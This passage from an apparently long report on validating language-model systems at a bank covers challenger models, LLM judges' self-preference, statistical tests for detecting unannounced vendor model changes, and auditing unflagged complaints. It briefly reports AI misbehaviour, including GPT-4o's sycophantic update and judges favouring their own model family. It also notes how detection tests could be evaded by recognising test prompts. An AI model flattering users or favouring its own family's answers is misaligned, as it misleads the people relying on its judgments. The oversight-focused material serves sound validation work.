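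A much weaker challenger may catch more of a leading model's errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. The small models were wrong about 34% of the time, compared with about 8% for the three best. The formula implies that a small model would disagree with about 55% of a leading model's errors, while a second leading model would disagree with about 40%. But the small model would disagree with the leading model on 35% of all cases, compared with 6.5% for a second leading model, so reviewers would have over five times as much to read. A weak challenger is therefore much more useful for occasional checks than for daily review of every disagreement.

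Human challengers make fairly different errors from a model, but they may lose this advantage if they see the model's answer first. In Shi and colleagues' study, groups of three people working without AI assistance correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong. When the reviewers saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, the figure fell to 20.6%. The study didn't establish that the assistance caused the whole fall, but it is safer for experts to decide before they see either system's answer. Even when people work without assistance, their errors overlap somewhat with a model's, as *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found for forecasts.

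### Looking for errors that both systems make

Validators should also have experts read a random sample of the complaints that neither system flagged. This can reveal shared errors, including kinds that nobody thought of, but such errors are rare. In the example with *r* = 0.5, both systems miss 11 serious complaints a month, among about 8,000 that neither flags. A random sample of 300 would contain none of them about two times in three. Finding none in 300 would also be consistent with a rate of 1%, or 80 missed complaints a month. The bank therefore needs to combine samples from many months, or to sample more heavily from groups in which both systems are likely to fail and reweight the results.

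Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that takes less work and finds some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answers. Each model judges two statements, exactly one of which is true. For a complaint, these could be "This complaint must go to a specialist" and "This complaint can stay in the ordinary queue", sent in separate calls. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If both models do this, they share an error, and a person should read the complaint.

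On three of the paper's datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. The check can't detect models that are consistently wrong. If both models reject the first statement about the headscarf complaint and accept the second, there is no contradiction, and the complaint stays in the wrong queue.

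The bank can also measure the correlation on its own labeled cases. In the earlier comparison, the rented system missed 12 complaints. The classifier missed 9 of those and caught the other 3, or 25%. The correlation was about 0.54. With so few misses, the interval around that 25% runs from about 9% to 53%. So even 400 serious complaints leave a lot of doubt about how useful the challenger is, and validators should add new misses to the calculation as they find them.

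A low correlation can also be misleading when the bank uses several models. Hossain and colleagues altered the reference labels in one dataset so that a group of judges with the same bias would fail together. The average correlation between all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, even though their majority decisions had become less reliable. It is better to check which models fail together, and on which types of complaint, than to rely on one average.

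### Judges that favor similar models

Shared errors are also a problem when a language model judges whether the champion or the challenger wrote the better summary. If the judge is prone to the same error as the champion, it will mark that error as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

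A judge may prefer its own family's answers because it is biased or because those answers are better. To separate the two, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. In 9,312 judgments involving four families of open-weight models, each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in their own family than from the other judges. A simpler calculation compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. It made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

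The bias does not always change the result. *CAREBench* (2026) found modest leniency towards the judge's own family in a test of child safety, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. Such leniency could more easily change the ranking when a bank compares two models with similar scores.

Hiding the models' names won't do much to stop a judge from favoring its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studied medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the effect. Removing the scoring criteria did not weaken it. Validators should choose a judge from a different model family than either competitor and calibrate it separately on each system's outputs. When the decision is close, they should have experts compare a sample of the summaries without knowing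 which system wrote them.

### Separating a change in the complaints from a change in the model

Suppose the champion flagged 12% of complaints in March and 9% in June. Customers may have had fewer serious problems, or the vendor may have changed the model. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) treats silent provider updates and input shifts as separate causes of drift, and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also separates changing data from new model versions. The bank's response depends on the cause, but the bank can't identify it from the champion's flag rate alone.

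A fixed challenger works like the control group in an experiment. The bank runs the same open-weight model, with the same prompt, documents, settings and software, on the complaints from both months. Only the complaints differ, so any large change in the challenger's flag rate must come from them. If its rate falls from 13% to 10%, the complaints are probably different. If it falls only to 12.5%, the complaints seem to account for about half a point of the champion's three-point fall. To explain the other 2.5 points, the bank should first check whether its own staff changed the champion's prompt, documents or filters, and then suspect the vendor.

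A second rented model is a poor control because its vendor may change it too. The old classifier would work if the bank keeps an unchanged copy when it retrains the one in use. The control has to respond to changes in the complaints in roughly the same way as the champion, but it doesn't have to be especially accurate.

That last condition can fail if, for example, a new kind of scam appears in May and the champion recognizes it but the older open-weight model does not. The champion's flag rate then rises while the challenger's stays flat, the same pattern a vendor update could produce. To tell the two apart, validators can send the March complaints through the champion again. If the share it flags has changed by more than its usual variation between runs, the cause can't be a change in what customers write.

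## How can validators detect a change the vendor has not announced?

Validators can detect many unannounced changes by sending a model the same prompts repeatedly and comparing the answers. The cheapest of these tests cost a few dollars a year and detect changes far too small for a customer to notice. But a detected change doesn't show whether the bank's system now handles complaints worse, and some changes that would hurt customers can go undetected by all of the tests.

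### What can change behind the same name

When the bank's software requests a model by name, the vendor's computers determine what answers. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the parts that a vendor can change without changing the name. Besides the obvious one, the weights, the vendor may edit a hidden *system prompt* that it adds to every request, tighten the filters that block misuse, or install new serving software that rounds numbers differently. It may also store the weights less precisely to save money, route some requests to other hardware, or give one region a version that other regions don't have yet. Most of these changes are ordinary maintenance rather than deception.

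In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI blamed a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and withdrew it within four days, according to Ristea and Mavroudis. The model kept the name GPT-4o throughout. Changes to hidden prompts have also caused problems. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on X ran with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

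Answers can also get worse when the weights and the prompt have not changed. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults affected Anthropic's Claude models. InfoQ (2025) describes a routing error that hit 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, a server misconfiguration that corrupted some outputs for several days, and a compiler fault that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The symptoms differed between platforms, so users' reports did not point to a single cause. Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. On September 12 it announced that it had found the causes and deployed mitigations, and it closed the incident five days later (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025). Willison (2025) quotes the company's statement that it never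 lowers quality because of demand or server load, but even a bank that fully trusts this promise is not protected against accidental faults.

In a later case, the fault was in the products around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints in spring 2026 to three changes that affected Claude Code (its programming tool), its kit for building agents, and its Cowork product, but not the API. A bank that tested only through the API would have found nothing wrong while its programmers got worse answers from Claude Code, so validators should test through the same route that staff or customers use.

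*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) first drew wide attention to the problem, but it compared two releases that OpenAI offered under separate dates and didn't catch a vendor secretly altering one release. It tested whether the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 could tell if each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while that of the cheaper GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Much of GPT-4's fall came from its response to one instruction. The prompt told it to think step by step, which the March version did and the June version mostly didn't, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. The study is a good reason to repeat validation when moving to a new version, because a prompt that worked well on the old one may stop working.

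### Does a pinned version stay the same?

Many vendors offer a *pinned version*, a dated model name that they say will keep pointing to the same model. A bank should use one where it can, since an undated name may switch to a newer model without the bank doing anything. Even with a pinned version, parts of the system behind the name may still change.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested this with OpenAI's "system fingerprint", a short code that OpenAI returned with each answer to identify the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names in batches of 100 identical calls and collected 69,600 codes. The steadiest pinned name, a GPT-4o version from May 2024, returned 37 different codes, the most common of which accounted for only 18.8% of its answers, and a pinned version of GPT-4.1 returned 163 different codes.

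The fingerprint study concludes that the codes can't establish which system a validator tested. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that the answers changed 37 or 163 times. OpenAI has never fully explained what the code covers, and two codes could come from two groups of servers running the same model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, which looked at the outputs themselves, found no changes in 19 OpenAI services during 2025, although its monitoring ended before the fingerprint study began. The best reading of both studies is that the system behind a pinned model name changes constantly, usually with little effect on the answers. OpenAI has also deprecated the code and left it out of its newer interface, so a bank can log it where it exists but shouldn't base its monitoring on it.

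### Scoring a canary set

The simplest test is a *canary set*, a fixed set of prompts that the bank sends repeatedly to see whether the answers have changed. For the complaints system, it could contain 200 old complaints with expert labels. Validators send the complaints through the system every day with the same prompt, documents and settings, and save every answer. They should also send the complaints straight to the vendor's model. If the full system's answers change but the model's don't, the cause is probably in the bank's documents, filters or software.

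The canary set needs harmless complaints as well as serious ones. In Chen and colleagues' test, the June version of GPT-4 classified almost every number as composite. It scored about 50% because half of the numbers were prime, but it would have scored nearly 100% on composite numbers alone. Similarly, a system that had started flagging every complaint would get a perfect score on a canary set with only serious ones.

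Small sets are poor at detecting small falls in accuracy. Suppose the system is right about 97% of a random sample of 200 complaints in March, and about 94% of a different sample of 200 in June. The number of errors has doubled, from 6 to 12. To judge whether luck could explain this, validators divide the difference by its standard error, using the average of the two rates, 95.5%:

$$z = \frac{0.97-0.94}{\sqrt{0.955\times 0.045\times\left(\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{200}\right)}} \approx 1.45$$

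The usual threshold for significance is 1.96, so the result is too weak to show a change. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would occur about 15% of the time. With samples of 200, the test would detect a real fall from 97% to 94% only about 30% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the bank would need about 750 complaints in each sample.

Reusing the same 200 complaints lets validators apply McNemar's test to the answers that changed. If six answers went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right, the probability of a split that uneven by chance is about 3%. If eight got worse and two got better, the score falls by the same three points, but the probability rises to 11%.

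Validators should also count how many answers changed, regardless of whether they were right. Chen and colleagues call this the mismatch. On a counting task, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June. A system that fixes its errors on ten complaints and makes new errors on ten others keeps the same score, even though it has changed. The bank needs to compare the mismatch with the number of answers that differ between two runs on the same day. If same-day runs normally differ on four answers out of 200, a mismatch of fourteen deserves attention.

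The bank cannot sample the March model in June, so it should run the canary set many times at the start, on different days and at different hours. If it keeps only one run and that run scored unusually well by chance, every later day will look like a decline.

### Comparing the text of the answers

Other tests compare the wording of answers without judging whether they are right, which avoids the need for expert labels. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether two piles of text could have come from the same model. Call the old answers *y* and the new ones *z*, and let *k* measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are. The test statistic, the *maximum mean discrepancy*, is

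$$\text{MMD} = E[k(y,y')] + E[k(z,z')] - 2E[k(y,z)]$$

where *E* means the average over pairs of answers. If the model hasn't changed, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the result is close to zero.

For a yes-or-no flag, let *k* be 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't. If the old model flags a certain complaint 95% of the time, two of its answers agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). If the new model flags it 80% of the time, two of its answers agree 68% of the time, and an old and a new answer agree 77% of the time. The statistic is 0.905 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.77, or 0.045.

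For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts have the same word fragment or character. To decide whether the statistic is too large to be due to chance, validators can pool the old and new answers, split them at random into two groups, recalculate the statistic, and repeat this about a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a statistic at least as large as the original, they conclude that the model has changed.

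With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, this test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against versions of open-weight models that had less precise weights or put a hidden watermark in their text. For most replacements of one model by another, it detected the change every time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar each, and 11 didn't match the weights Meta had published. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed doing anything that might alter the outputs. A bank that rents a closed model has no published weights to compare with, but it can use its stored answers as the reference.

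Agents also choose tools, so they need a different comparison. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to those choices. If a complaints agent used to look up a customer's earlier complaints in nine cases out of ten and now does so in only six, the test can detect the change without comparing any text.

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) reduces each text to one number, such as its word count, and applies the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*. For every possible length, validators calculate the share of old texts and the share of new texts at or below that length. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. In tests on fictional reviews, news stories and tweets generated with older OpenAI models, word count worked better than more elaborate measures of style or emotion.

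The test can detect a change that affects only a few answers, but it needs many texts. When one pile contained three percentage points more text from the newer model than the other, the test detected the difference from word counts in 97% of comparisons with 11,000 texts in each pile. At two points, it never detected the difference with 11,000 texts in each pile, but did in 84% of comparisons with 22,000. If only 3% of the texts come from a different model, the gap between the two curves can't exceed 3 points. For large piles of *n* texts each, a gap has to exceed about 1.36√(2/*n*) to be significant at the 5% level, so the bank needs at least 4,100 texts in each pile to detect such a change, even in the best case.

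The bank's 10,000 complaint summaries a month would supply enough text to test for a change at no extra cost. But summaries also get longer when customers write longer complaints, so the bank should use fixed prompts or check any result against an unchanged challenger model.

This method can also reveal that there is a hidden prompt, but not what it contains. Dima and colleagues had a Llama model write 3,000 book reviews, then added a line telling it to ignore the sentence "You are the darkest and saddest LLM ever." The average sentiment score of the reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42. A matching line about the "brightest and happiest" model also lowered the score, to 0.48. Both changes were easy to detect, but the lower score would have misled anyone trying to infer the content of the second line.

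### Checking against a local copy

If the bank rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, it can download the same model and compare the two. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 ordinary prompts to the rented service once each, and get 100 answers to every prompt from the local copy. They score each answer by how far down the local model's list of likely next words its words tend to be, then rank the rented answer among the 100 local ones. If the two models are the same, the rented answer is equally likely to take any rank, so the ranks spread out evenly over many prompts, whereas ranks that bunch together show that the models differ.

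Zhu and colleagues also tested what happens when only some answers come from an altered model. On average across all shares from none to 100%, their test detected models with 4-bit weights 39% to 64% of the time, and models with 8-bit weights only 5% to 13% of the time, which is little better than its 5% false-alarm rate. It did much better with hidden prompts meant to remove a model's safety training, detecting them at least 86% of the time.

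The experiment also exposed a flaw in comparing text character by character. One hosting company left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, and the comparison flagged that service every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the comparison flagged the service only 21% of the time.

A bank can't use the rank test on a closed model because there is no local copy. The test may still help check an open-weight challenger that somebody else hosts.

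### Tracking the probabilities behind an answer

Some vendors return *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the model's highest next-word probabilities. These contain much more information than the word alone. If the probability of "escalate" falls from 80% to 77%, the system will usually give the same answer, but the log probability changes from −0.22 to −0.26.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends a single letter, "x", and asks for one word or word fragment in reply. It repeats this many times, because the log probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, and calculates the average for each candidate word before and after. The statistic is the average difference over all *K* candidates:

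$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\bar a_i^{\text{old}} - \bar a_i^{\text{new}}\right|$$

Random reshuffling then shows whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The test can detect a single step of fine-tuning, in which the developer adjusts the weights using one example. Any letter works because most changes to a model affect nearly all of its weights. At GPT-4.1's prices, sending the letter every hour for a year costs $0.14. Asking 100 multiple-choice questions every hour costs $332 a year, and the prompts for Gao and colleagues' test cost $146.

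The study found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the 189 services it monitored. The researchers had no official record to check against, so nobody knows how many were real. When they wrote to some of the companies, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly. All but three of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, so the paper's conclusion that undisclosed changes are pervasive applies better to companies that host open models than to OpenAI. The study found a suspected change to GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure, but none to a pinned version served by OpenAI. A bank that rents OpenAI's models through Azure should therefore monitor Azure's service.

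The main drawback is that few services return log probabilities. Only 23% of those the study could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors, did so. A March 2025 survey in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI returned up to 20 per word and Anthropic returned none.

### Prompts on which the model is undecided

Some of the same researchers later got similar sensitivity from the model's words alone. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts that leave the model almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words, a method they call B3IT.

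This test works because a low temperature exaggerates small differences in probability. Suppose a prompt gives two words a 50% chance each, and an update shifts them to 51.25% and 48.75%. At a temperature of 1, the change would be hard to notice. At 0.01, the favored word now appears 99.3% of the time, so a prompt that used to produce two different answers almost always produces one.

The bank sends a large number of very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature the vendor allows. It keeps five that gave more than one answer and runs each 50 times to establish a baseline. For every later check, it sends the five prompts three times each and compares the answers with the baseline.

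Using several prompts reduces false alarms. Three answers to an evenly tied prompt will all match 25% of the time by chance, but if all five prompts are evenly tied, this will happen on every one of them only about once in 1,000 checks. In their live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues also ignored any shift that lasted less than four days.

On a benchmark of small changes to open-weight models, B3IT, which uses only a model's output text, reached 90% accuracy at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Accuracy here is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score on the detection test than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 50%. The best other text-only method reached 61% at about the same cost and needed $67 to reach 88%. In a 23-day trial on 53 commercial services, B3IT found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of one hosting company, Together AI, confirmed one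 of them, a January 29, 2026 redirect of requests for a small Mistral model to a different model twice its size.

B3IT doesn't work on every service. Chauvin and colleagues found suitable prompts on 73% to 78% of 131 services, all fairly cheap, so the figure could be different for the expensive models a bank might use. The bank must also be able to set the temperature, which some models don't allow. The method failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because nobody could see the first word.

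The table compares what each test requires.

| Test | What the bank needs | Calls per check | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored canary set | Labeled complaints | 200 in the example | Often misses small changes |
| Text comparison (Gao and colleagues) | Stored answers | 250 | A formatting change can trigger it |
| Word counts (Dima and colleagues) | Stored texts | Thousands | No use for one-word answers |
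| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | A local copy of the model | 100, plus 10,000 local answers | Impossible with a closed model |
| Log probabilities (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*) | Log probabilities from the vendor | About 10 one-word answers | Most services don't return them |
| B3IT (Chauvin and colleagues) | Control of temperature and a visible first word | 15 one-word answers | Finds no suitable prompts on about a quarter of services |

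Even $332 a year is trivial for a bank next to the salary of one validator, though cost matters to researchers because they monitor hundreds of services. It makes sense to run a canary set daily because it is directly relevant to complaints, and to add log probabilities or B3IT as a sensitive early warning if the vendor's service allows it.

### What do the negative results mean for a bank?

Cai and colleagues tested methods for detecting whether a vendor is secretly running a cheaper version of the model it advertises, and most of them failed. Programs trained to distinguish a full-precision model's text from an 8-bit version's were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking the model to identify itself revealed its family name at best, and questions about its size or precision got reliable answers less than 5% of the time. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.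 A large Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% with 8-bit weights.

Gao and colleagues' test did much worse than in its original trial. On smaller models with 8-bit weights, its statistical power stayed below 20%. On larger ones it worked at first, but it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the altered model. Anthropic's routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak and much less at other times, so the test might miss a similar fault too. Running checks at different hours would improve the odds of detecting one.

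Not all of these results apply to a bank. Cai and colleagues compared rented services with copies on their own computers and found that the outputs never matched exactly over 100 prompts, even at temperature zero, possibly because of differences in hardware and software. A bank that compares a service with its own past answers avoids much of this problem, although a change in the vendor's hardware could still trigger an alarm. A bank also may not need to detect an 8-bit version that scores 0.4 points lower on a knowledge test if it handles complaints equally well.

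The tests above also assume that the vendor isn't trying to evade them, because a vendor that recognized the test prompts could answer them with the old model.

Cai and colleagues, like Ristea and Mavroudis, see more promise in *trusted execution environments*, sealed areas of a processor that can sign a statement of which software and weights they are running. The bank could check the signature on each answer. The method reduced throughput by less than 3% on a small Llama model handling 64 requests at once. However, only the vendor can install it, and the signature would presumably change each time the vendor did routine maintenance. An unchanged signature would be strong evidence that nothing had changed, but if the signature did change, the bank would still have to test whether the change mattered.

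### How many false alarms should a bank expect?

A daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate gives 3 or 4 false alarms a year for each system (365 × 0.01 = 3.65), so a bank with 30 such systems would get about 110 a year, or two a week. By comparison, the services in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* averaged 0.86 suspected changes a year each. If the complaints system's model changes about once a year and the test catches it, roughly four in five alarms will be false. Staff who investigate several false alarms will soon stop looking carefully.

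Validators can reduce false alarms by repeating a positive test at once and acting only if both results are positive. If the two tests were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 1% to 0.01%, or one every 27 years of daily testing. They aren't fully independent if both use the same baseline, so it is worth keeping a second set of baseline runs for the repeat. Requiring two positive results also reduces the power to detect real changes. A test that detects a certain change 80% of the time will detect it twice in a row only about 64% of the time.

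*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reported a change only if the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. This very high threshold suits a market survey, where a false accusation would be embarrassing. A bank has more to lose from a missed change and should probably accept a lower threshold.

Another option is to let weak evidence accumulate. The paper mentions a method called CUSUM, which engineers have used since the 1950s, though it didn't try it. Suppose the canary set normally produces 6 errors a day and the bank wants to know if the number rises to 12. Validators take the midpoint, 9, and update a running total every day:

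$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \text{errors today} - 9)$$

On a normal day the total stays at zero. One day with 12 errors raises it to 3, and the next normal day brings it back down. Four days in a row with 12 errors each raise it to 12, which could be the alarm level. The bank can choose that level by checking how high the total rises during its baseline runs.

### Does the change matter to the bank?

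An alarm from any of these tests is evidence only about the prompts in the test, however often the bank repeats them. The most sensitive tests are also the least informative about harm, because they can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which will rarely affect a customer, or a missing space, which shouldn't affect anyone. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two services on their statistic was only moderately related to the difference in the services' accuracy on a programming test (an R² of 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Some pairs of services were far apart on the statistic but about equally accurate, often because both did badly and made different mistakes.

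Validators should therefore follow an alarm with a larger test on labeled cases. Suppose B3IT detects a change in June, and the validators rerun the 400 serious complaints from the original approval. The system missed 12 of them then and misses 14 now, because it misses five that it used to catch and catches three that it used to miss. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.73, so the difference is not significant, but the 95% interval for the change in the miss rate runs from a fall of 0.9 percentage points to a rise of 1.9. At 200 serious complaints a month, a rise of 1.9 points would mean almost four more missed escalations. If the bank had decided in advance to tolerate a rise of no more than one point, this result would not show that the new version is acceptable, and the validators would need more cases.

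An important change can also fail to trigger an alarm. Suppose the vendor tightens a filter, and the model now refuses to read complaints that quote a slur. The letter "x" would not set off the filter, and B3IT's short prompts would miss the change too. If such complaints make up one in 500, a random canary set of 200 has about a two-in-three chance of containing none. Validators should deliberately add these cases, along with long letters, veiled allegations and any other complaint that the system must never miss. Someone should review every one whose answer changes, even if the overall score is good.

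## How can performance be tracked when correct answers come late or never?

Canary sets and test cases use complaints that experts have already labeled, but in daily operation the bank receives 10,000 new complaints a month and has labels for hardly any of them. Validators can still estimate the system's error rate, but only if experts also read some of the complaints that the system did not flag. Otherwise the bank learns mostly about errors that somebody happened to notice.

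### When does the bank learn the truth?

This depends on the use, and each kind of use hides different errors.

| When the truth arrives | Example | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Within days | Income read from a payslip | Wrong figures that look plausible |
| After months or years | Fraud, loan default | Recent errors, and good customers the bank turned away |
| Only when an expert judges | Summary of a complaint | Omissions, if the expert reads only the summary |
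| Only for some cases | Complaint that may need escalation | Complaints that nobody flagged |

Extracted data is the easiest to check, because the source document, such as a payslip, is still in the file. But many banks recheck only the values that fail an automatic test, such as an impossibly high income. If the system reads $4,300 as $3,400, the figure passes the test and the error goes uncorrected, so the log of corrections makes the system look more accurate than it is.

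Recent months of fraud data look better than older ones because customers take time to report fraud. Suppose they report 40% of frauds within 30 days and 90% within six months. If the system missed 20 frauds in May, the bank will know of about 8 after a month and 18 after six months. Validators should therefore compare months at the same age, or estimate the total by dividing the 8 by 0.4, which works as long as customers keep reporting at the same speed. In lending, the bank never learns whether an applicant it declined would have repaid. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a wrongly granted loan looks like a good outcome until the customer defaults.

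When the correct answer depends on expert judgment, the labels may be wrong. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured how much an AI system helped 51 people read medical images. Their accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% when scored against the original labels, but only from 78.4% to 80.8% when scored against an independent radiologist's standard on the 27 unambiguous images.

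The complaints system belongs in the last row of the table, because specialists read only the complaints it flags. If the system starts missing more complaints about discrimination, the specialists' queue gets shorter, and managers may well mistake that for an improvement.

### Results from a live system

Banks have published few monitoring results from live systems that use language models. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports some from the Singapore bank OCBC, which uses such a system to look for money mules, customers whose accounts launder the proceeds of fraud. An ordinary statistical model flags suspicious customers, and an open-weight language model on the bank's own hardware writes an explanation of each alert for an analyst. In the first month, analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules. Monthly alerts also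 rose from 211 to 302, so the number of confirmed mules rose from roughly 129 a month to roughly 269.

This is a real improvement, but we can learn little from it about the mules the system misses. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts can investigate about 100 of them, or 0.4%. The paper estimates that the model catches 82% of mules, but it calculated this from cases that analysts had reviewed, so mules nobody suspected don't count as misses. The team acknowledges this, and adds that police filings, one of its two sources of correct answers, can arrive late.

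The language model's contribution is harder to assess. Analysts said its explanations made alerts easier to review, but they read an explanation before deciding, which may have made them more likely to confirm the alert. In a separate test on 20 alerts, evaluators gave the chosen model 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. All three models tested sometimes exaggerated how much a factor had contributed, occasionally tenfold. The paper reports no error rate for explanations in live use.

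### Auditing the complaints that nobody flagged

The remedy is to have experts read a random sample of all complaints, whether or not the system flagged them. Missed escalations are rare, so it makes sense to sample more heavily where they are likely. This doesn't bias the result as long as every complaint has some chance of selection and the bank records that chance. If the audit selects complaint *i* with probability π, each missed escalation it finds counts as 1/π:

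$$\hat M = \sum_{i\ \text{found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

A complaint with a 2% chance of being selected for the audit counts as 50 complaints if it is selected, so every missed complaint counts once on average.

Suppose the system leaves 108,000 complaints unflagged in a year, and 12,000 of them look risky because they are long, come from someone who has complained before, or were flagged by the challenger. Every month, experts read 250 of the 1,000 risky complaints (25%) and 160 of the other 8,000 (2%). Over the year, they find 15 missed escalations in the risky group and one in the other group. Scaling these up by the sampling rates gives an estimated total of 15 × 4 + 1 × 50, or 110. If specialists confirmed 2,290 serious complaints among the flagged ones, the system missed an estimated 110 out of 2,400, or 4.6%. A bank that counted only the 16 misses it had found would report 0.7%.

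The 4.6% is still very rough, because finding one miss in the larger group's sample is consistent with anywhere from 1 to about 280 misses in the whole group. The estimated total would be most precise if the bank divided the reading in proportion to each group's size times its standard deviation, √(*p*(1−*p*)), where *p* is the group's miss rate. Here, about 72% of the audit would come from the larger group instead of 39%. But the audit would then find about 9 missed complaints a year instead of 16. Each of those is a customer the bank could still help, so a bank could reasonably prefer the less precise estimate.

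The argument for auditing the cases a model does not flag also applies to sanctions screening, in which banks compare customers' names with lists of sanctioned people. Nearly all the resulting alerts are false. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, had three open-weight models clear such alerts for invented customers under a written policy. The models failed to escalate 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed people. Reviewers who checked only the escalated alerts would miss these errors, so Huyut recommends drawing the sample for human review from the cleared alerts. Reading the models' reasons would not have been enough. In 17 of its 24 misses, one model cleared the person even though its own assessment of the name and date of birth called for escalation.

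Even more errors happened before the models received any input. The name-matching software found only 69% of listed people whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings. The others never produced an alert, so an audit that starts from the alerts can't find them. For the same reason, an audit of the complaints system needs to sample from everything customers sent, including messages that staff never recorded as complaints.

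Ordinary review of some unflagged cases also protects a bank when the AI misses errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on American food-assistance payments. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of 100%, the number of jurisdictions that met the target fell from 21 to 17 if people reviewed only flagged cases, and from 27 to 25 if they also reviewed some unflagged cases.

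### Why can cheaper signals mislead?

Experts can read only a few hundred complaints a month, so banks also watch signals that take almost no effort to collect. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring practice, found that teams rely heavily on such proxies and concluded that existing methods are better at finding visible changes than at showing whether a change is harmful.

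The most popular proxy is the override rate, the share of the system's flags that specialists overturn. Suppose 5% of flags are wrong and specialists overturn 80% of the wrong ones. The override rate is then 4%. If errors double to 10% but overworked specialists overturn only 40% of them, the rate is still 4%. Validators can tell these cases apart by planting known errors in the queue. If specialists catch 40% of the planted errors and rarely overturn a correct flag, the true error rate is about 4% divided by 0.4, or 10%.

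An override doesn't prove that the model was wrong, either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in the courts, found that judges often depart from an algorithm's recommendation but that only some of them do better than the algorithm. In lending, *Unequal Uncertainty* warns that an override can itself be discriminatory, for example when a lender rejects an applicant the model would have accepted.

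Repeat complaints are useful evidence, but customers who don't know that a specialist should have called them won't complain that nobody did. Repeat complaints may also fall because the bank has made its web form harder to find. The number of escalations can stay the same even if the system starts escalating 20 angry letters about parking instead of 20 fraud reports.

Proxies are good for deciding which complaints belong in the risky part of the audit, but a poor basis for reporting an error rate.

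### How often do reviewers accept wrong answers?

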